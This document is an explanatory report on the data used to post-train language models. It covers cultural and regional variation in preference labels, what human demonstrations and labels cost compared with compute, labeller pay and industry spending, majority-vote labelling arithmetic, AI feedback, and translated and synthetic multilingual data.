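Participants from different regions ranked the models differently. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Rankings of the leading models also varied considerably between random groups of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be noise. The sample was also limited, since every participant spoke English and a disproportionate share were White, Western and educated.

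Kirk and colleagues also simulated different groups of Americans choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, results were slightly better for the population as a whole than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but worse for people who weren't white.

Recruiting more varied people to compare models' answers doesn't help if the answers are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and this range matched only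 41% of people's preferences.

The reward-model loss shows why this matters, because it depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose someone scores an answer as $as + bh$, where $s$ is how traditional the answer is, $h$ is how helpful it is, and $a$ and $b$ are how much the person cares about each. The difference between two answers is

$$a(s_1 - s_2) + b(h_1 - h_2)$$

If both answers are equally secular, the first term is zero whatever the value of $a$. The person's choice then contains no information about how much they value tradition, and collecting more such choices wouldn't provide any.

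To address this, the team asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values in a single response. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In a training experiment, a GPT-4o judge chose the answers that best matched a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, barely moved towards that value. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

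Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

### Culture in the training data

Labelers can also express views only on subjects that the prompts raise. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how often training data mention anything cultural. They used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million samples for cultural content, subject, task and the places discussed, and a separate program to identify each sample's language. Cultural content included local knowledge, social norms, preferences and stereotypes, as well as simple references to things like food and holidays.

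| Dataset | Use | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct, used for Olmo 3 | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning traces | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary published in August, describes a consistent loss of cultural content after pretraining. Subject matter is a large part of the reason, as mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged SFT prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts. The decline isn't quite steady, though, since the preference set has a higher share of cultural content than the SFT set.

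The drop from 65% is probably exaggerated. The team tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the other sets, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a local dish. The comparison with real conversations is fairer because the team tagged only the users' messages. Cultural content is about half as common in Olmo 3's SFT prompts as in those messages.

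The individual tags are unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the tagger's agreement with the human majority on cultural content ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement between people was also limited, ranging from 0.24 to 0.57. Differences as large as the one between Aya and Dolci Instruct should be real despite these errors, but small ones may not be.

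Sahu and colleagues then used the tags in training. Further fine-tuning Tiny Aya on only the cultural samples barely changed its score on a test of social norms and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. They also fine-tuned the base model on all the samples, with the tags added as text. This raised accuracy on social norms to 73.4%, from 65.4% with the same data without tags, and the mathematics score didn't fall. Accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge fell by 1 point, which suggests that tags can help a model use what is in the data but can't supply missing knowledge.

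### What adding languages can fix

Data in more languages does not automatically bring in more cultures, because language is a poor proxy for culture. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset one at a time, the number of places it mentioned kept rising, but the share of cultural content levelled off. Data in one language can also cover the countries where it is spoken very unevenly. Among the Portuguese samples in CulturaX with cultural content and an identifiable place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal.

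Tests of finished models suggest the same. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares models from Google and OpenAI with answers to the World Values Survey. In Portuguese, models with better language skills matched local values more closely, but the pattern was inconsistent in some other languages. *MSQA* (2026) tests 21 models on 1,064 questions written for 11 language groups and finds that fluency can hide weak local knowledge. Letting the models look up information helped only a little, and unevenly. *CultureScope* (2025), which covers Spanish and Chinese cultures, finds that more reasoning doesn't reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge either.

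Adding languages helps most when a model already behaves well in English and needs to do the same in other languages. Translated refusals may be enough to stop a model from giving harmful answers in Slovenian. But a translated English dataset keeps the original's choice of subjects and its labelers' opinions. Changing those requires collecting prompts from people in other places, showing them answers that differ in ways they care about, and having them judge those answers.

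Even among people who use the same language, one model can't match everyone's preferences. In PRISM's representative American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

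## What do demonstrations and preference labels cost, and what can replace them?

The supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. For the 175B model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.) Yet most of the comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons".

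The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Labour depends on the number of items and how long each one takes to write or judge, so its cost doesn't change with the size of the model.

Suppose a rented chip sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and costs $3 an hour. A petaflop/s-day then takes 60 hours and costs $180, so InstructGPT's two stages would cost about $12,000. If a contractor earns $20 an hour and needs 15 minutes per demonstration, the 12,725 demonstrations cost about $64,000, excluding the cost of ranking answers. For the 1.3B model, the compute cost falls to roughly $90, but the demonstrations still cost $64,000. These rates are illustrative, and OpenAI's chips were slower, but the estimate shows why labels can be the main expense for someone fine-tuning a small model.

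### Pay and prices

Pay for helping to train language models ranges from under $2 to $1,000 an hour. Kenyan workers who removed offensive content from text for ChatGPT typically earned less than $2 an hour, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which cites an investigation by TIME. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The $1,000 figure comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The same article reports that about 30,000 people work by the hour for Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train other companies' models.

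Most of these contractors earn far less than the top rates or work very few hours. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The contractors' share comes to about $410 million, or $2.3 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is less than $14,000 each for six months, which someone paid $400 an hour would earn in 34 hours.

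The developer also pays the middleman. If the worker receives two-thirds of the price, an hour of work that earns the worker $40 costs the developer $60.

Prices per item vary even more than pay, because some items take minutes and others take days. According to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a record of a real user's behaviour sells in China for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of complicated work across several programs sells for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 developing 200 professional tasks for a test of AI models, or over $2,500 per task. By contrast, comparing two short summaries cost about 67 cents in 2023, according to an estimate discussed below.

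### What the laboratories spend

The most widely quoted estimate is that each leading AI company spends about $1 billion a year on data such as demonstrations and preference labels. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), a June 2025 TIME article, attributes it to Garrett Lord. He runs Handshake, which sells this kind of data, so he knows the market but also benefits if it looks large.

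Other estimates are higher. *Feeding the machine* reports rough figures from investors and industry insiders that put spending at over $10 billion for 2025. The vast majority came from about five companies, which would average nearly $2 billion each. Single contracts are much smaller, but large developers buy from several suppliers at once. Google, which was the largest customer of the labelling company Scale AI, paid it $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay $200 million in 2025, according to VnExpress.

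Mercor's accounts are the firmest evidence for 2026. Model developers provided roughly $560 million of its revenue in the first half of the year, about 91% of the total, and its annualized revenue in June was $2 billion. Z Finance cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Mercor's rival Surge AI in 2024. If Surge hasn't shrunk, the two suppliers together take in more than $3 billion a year, so Lord's estimate looks plausible for 2026, and perhaps low. For comparison, Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry* put the whole US market at $2.7 to $5.0 billion in 2024.

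Chinese laboratories seem to spend much less. The six largest pay US data-labelling companies about $500 million a year in total, an average of $83 million each, according to a Forbes report relayed by EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Z Finance estimates China's core budget for advanced data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or about $150 to $300 million, so the two estimates must cover different spending, or one of them is wrong.

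Even $2 billion a year is small compared with what the largest developers spend on compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, nearly $40 billion a year, a data budget of $1 billion would be about 2.5% of the compute bill, and $2 billion would be about 5%. A university that starts from a free base model has no such bill, so a few thousand hours of expert labour could be its largest expense.

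### One label or three

Suppose a developer has $180,000 to spend on preference comparisons. Labelers earn $40 an hour and spend six minutes on each pair, so a label costs $6, with $4 going to the labeler and $2 to the middleman. The developer can buy 30,000 comparisons with one label each, or 10,000 with three labels each, decided by majority vote.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Assume that every labeler is right with the same probability $p$ and that their errors are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

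$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

A majority of three is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

The developer can get the same 93% more cheaply by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. That happens 27% of the time, so each comparison needs 2.27 labels on average instead of 3.

To compare these plans, the developer needs to know how much wrong labels reduce the value of the data. Roughly, each wrong label cancels a right one, so labels with accuracy $q$ carry a signal $2q-1$ times as strong as perfect labels, while the random variation stays about the same. This makes $n$ such labels about as informative as $n(2q-1)^2$ perfect ones.

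| How to spend $180,000 | Comparisons | Correct | Worth in error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 30,000 | 84% | 13,800 |
| Three labels each | 10,000 | 93% | 7,400 |
| Two labels, and a third if they disagree | 13,200 | 93% | 9,800 |

OpenAI's choice of one label was therefore sensible for training data. But by the formula that Anthropic's researchers fitted to their own reward models, using 13,800 comparisons instead of 7,400 would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

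The answer changes if the comparisons themselves are expensive. Suppose that producing a prompt and two answers costs $c$ times as much as one label. Three labels become the better buy when

$$\frac{0.742}{3+c} > \frac{0.46}{1+c}$$

The numerators are the values of $(2q-1)^2$ for three labels and for one. Three labels are worth buying when $c$ is above about 2.3, or above about 1.1 if the developer buys the third label only when needed. When a model writes both answers to a prompt that a user has already sent, $c$ is close to zero. If a doctor spends an hour writing a case that another doctor can judge in ten minutes, $c$ is about 6. Repeated labels also make sense when there are no more prompts to buy, as may happen in a language with few users.

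Test sets need repeated labels more than training sets do, because errors in a test set don't average out. With single labels, a perfect reward model would score 84%. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 70% with single labels and 76% with majority labels. Early reward models scored around 72%, and some of their apparent weakness may therefore be due to errors in the test labels.

All of this holds only if labelers make independent mistakes about pairs that have a right answer. Agreement would also be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and the rest were toss-ups, since two people would agree on half of the toss-ups by chance (46% + 27% = 73%). A third vote can help identify pairs on which people differ, but it can't make the label for a toss-up more correct, because a toss-up has no right answer.

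The agreement figures suggest that at least some of the disagreement is of this kind. OpenAI's second group of contractors did not take the screening test, but they agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. In an earlier project on summaries, even the researchers agreed only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues see repeated labels mainly as a way to find such disagreements. They also point out that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text particularly affects a minority group.

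The developer could also spend the extra money on better judgements instead of more votes. A majority vote won't correct a mistake that labelers share because none of them can check a fact. Giving labelers notes, search engines and other tools made a large difference in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments.

### Feedback from a model

A language model can also provide the preference labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google gave a large model a text and two summaries, and had it reason about them before giving the probability that each was better. They asked twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because the order often affects which answer a model prefers. They then trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

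People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. In a direct comparison, neither method beat the other. The results for helpful conversation were similar. With AI feedback, 88% of answers were rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

The team estimated the cost of each label from 2023 prices. The judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61, twice, at 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written:

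$$2 \times (0.83 \times \$0.03 + 0.061 \times \$0.06) \approx \$0.06$$

A commercial labelling service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, so having a person read 304 words would cost about $0.67. At 6 cents per comparison, the $180,000 in the earlier example would buy 3 million comparisons.

Those comparisons wouldn't be worth a hundred times as much as 30,000 human ones, because returns fall off quickly and a model tends to repeat its errors. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate them in every pair, and asking it three times won't help. Summaries are also easy to judge because everything the judge needs is on the page. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments, language models added almost nothing as judges until they had examples of human judgements. This suggests using a small amount of careful human labelling to guide a large amount of machine labelling.

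Some of the benefit credited to AI feedback may also come from compensating for weak demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that developers often used GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge answers. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations too, supervised fine-tuning alone outperformed the existing pipelines with AI feedback. A developer with access to a strong model should therefore try using it to write demonstrations before using it to judge answers.

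### Demonstrations from a model

Model-written demonstrations are even cheaper relative to human ones. The Stanford team behind Alpaca paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 of them in 2023, or about one cent each. At the rates in the InstructGPT example, a contractor's demonstration costs $5. Because of this difference, developers could increase the number of demonstrations much faster than the number of human comparisons.

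The student model then depends on its teacher's quality and terms of use. In the experiments on repeated data, reasoning traces from a weak model were almost useless, even in larger numbers. The terms of many commercial models restrict training on their output. Alpaca's factual errors and faulty reasoning also pass into its translations, which include many of the multilingual datasets described below.

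The low price also encourages fraud. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled, and the rest was padding. The article doesn't show how common this is, but it reports that buyers now train a model with and without each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. Buyers can afford these tests because, as with InstructGPT, a fine-tuning run can cost much less than the data.

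### Scores from a program

A program can replace the judge for tasks with a checkable result. Once someone has written the problem and the check, each additional score costs almost nothing. If a task costs $2,500 to develop and a model attempts it 10,000 times, each scored answer costs 25 cents, whereas a human comparison costs $6 in the example above. The cost shifts from labour to compute, because the model has to generate the answers.

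Human work also shifts from judging to designing tasks. *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) describes companies that hire experts and build software environments in which models can practise. Mercor bought one such company, Deeptune, in July 2026. An expert's error can be serious here, because training may reward it thousands of times.

Programs can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful. In the experiments with Qwen3, training on answers checked by programs improved conversation, but training with a reward model and open-ended prompts improved it much more. So for chat, checkers reduce the need for preference labels but don't remove it.

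### Translated data

Developers who want data in other languages can translate English data, ask native speakers to write new data, or generate it with a model. They usually start with translation because it is cheap and doesn't change the answers to mathematics problems.

It also carries over every error in the original and adds new ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *MIDB*, cite an earlier study of Alpaca translated with Google Translate, which found an average error rate of around 30% in five low-resource languages. To see what was wrong with such data, the team at Huawei had professional linguists correct 36,800 machine-translated demonstrations in 16 languages. The corrections fell into three groups:

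| Type of correction | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 22.9% | an answer that leaves out intermediate steps |
| Translation | 24.4% | the word "if" in a program, translated so that the program no longer runs |
| Localisation | 52.7% | a Japanese request for punctuation marks, answered with English ones |

More than half of the corrections were needed because the text didn't suit its new readers. Better translation software would not fix these, since even an accurate translation can cover a topic that doesn't suit them, such as English punctuation. A model trained on uncorrected data named Spanish as a popular second language in Greece. The team suspects it learned this from text about the United States. The linguists worked on low-quality examples, so these percentages describe the kinds of error, not how common errors are in the whole dataset.

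The corrections took over 485 person-days, at about 76 corrections per person per day. At that speed, correcting all 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations in all 16 languages would take nearly 11,000 person-days. The team instead trained an 8B model on the most heavily revised 30% of the corrections and used it to revise the rest. Models fine-tuned on the revised data did better, with gains of 25.9% in Vietnamese and 19.5% on questions about five non-English cultures. As in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people handled a sample and a model extended their work.

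### Native writing and synthetic data

Native speakers who write demonstrations can choose the topics as well as the wording. For the Aya dataset, about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote or edited about 204,000 demonstrations in 65 languages. At $40 an hour, this work would have cost over $800,000 even if each demonstration took only six minutes, and writing a good answer usually takes longer. The volunteers also included material that translation would have missed, which helps explain why cultural content is so much more common in Aya than in Olmo 3's SFT set. But some languages attract fewer volunteers than others, so a volunteer project can't guarantee enough data in any particular language.

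Salamanca and colleagues combined translation with synthetic data for Tiny Aya. They tested two translation models on every language and used the better one for each. If an English answer was good enough, they translated it along with its prompt. Otherwise, they translated only the prompt and produced a new answer:

1. For some of the conversational data, a model rewrites the translated prompt to sound natural, replaces foreign references with local ones, or makes the task harder.
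2. Three large models each answer the prompt in the target language.
3. One of those models, Command A, combines the best parts of all three answers.

Using several teachers helps because one model may write fluent Telugu but get facts wrong, while another gets the facts right but writes less fluently. Some independent evidence supports writing new answers in the target language instead of translating them. In the preference experiments with Aya 23, the reward model nearly always scored new answers higher than translated ones, though the two kinds also came from different models. Synthetic data can't help much where all the teachers are weak, and large models are often weakest in the languages with the least human-written data.

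Whether to have native speakers write examples or to translate existing ones should depend on how many examples the task needs. If a native speaker takes 15 minutes per demonstration and costs the developer $60 an hour, each demonstration costs $15. Aya 7B stopped improving at 400 conversations per language, which would cost $6,000, little enough to justify having native speakers write them. Five thousand mathematics solutions per language would cost $75,000. It makes more sense to translate those and pay someone to check a sample, since numbers and proofs depend less on local culture.

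### The work that remains

People still have to decide what counts as a good answer, write tasks that models can't yet write reliably, and check the model judges and automated checkers. Some of this is well-paid expert work. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance. People are also hard to replace where model judges are weakest, such as in Yoruba, or where the answer depends on values that differ between countries.

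Low-paid work hasn't disappeared either. Milagros Miceli of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, who studies data workers, told Perrigo in 2025 that their number was growing. Much of the new work in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines is checking that existing models behave as intended, and many of the people doing it used to label data or moderate content.
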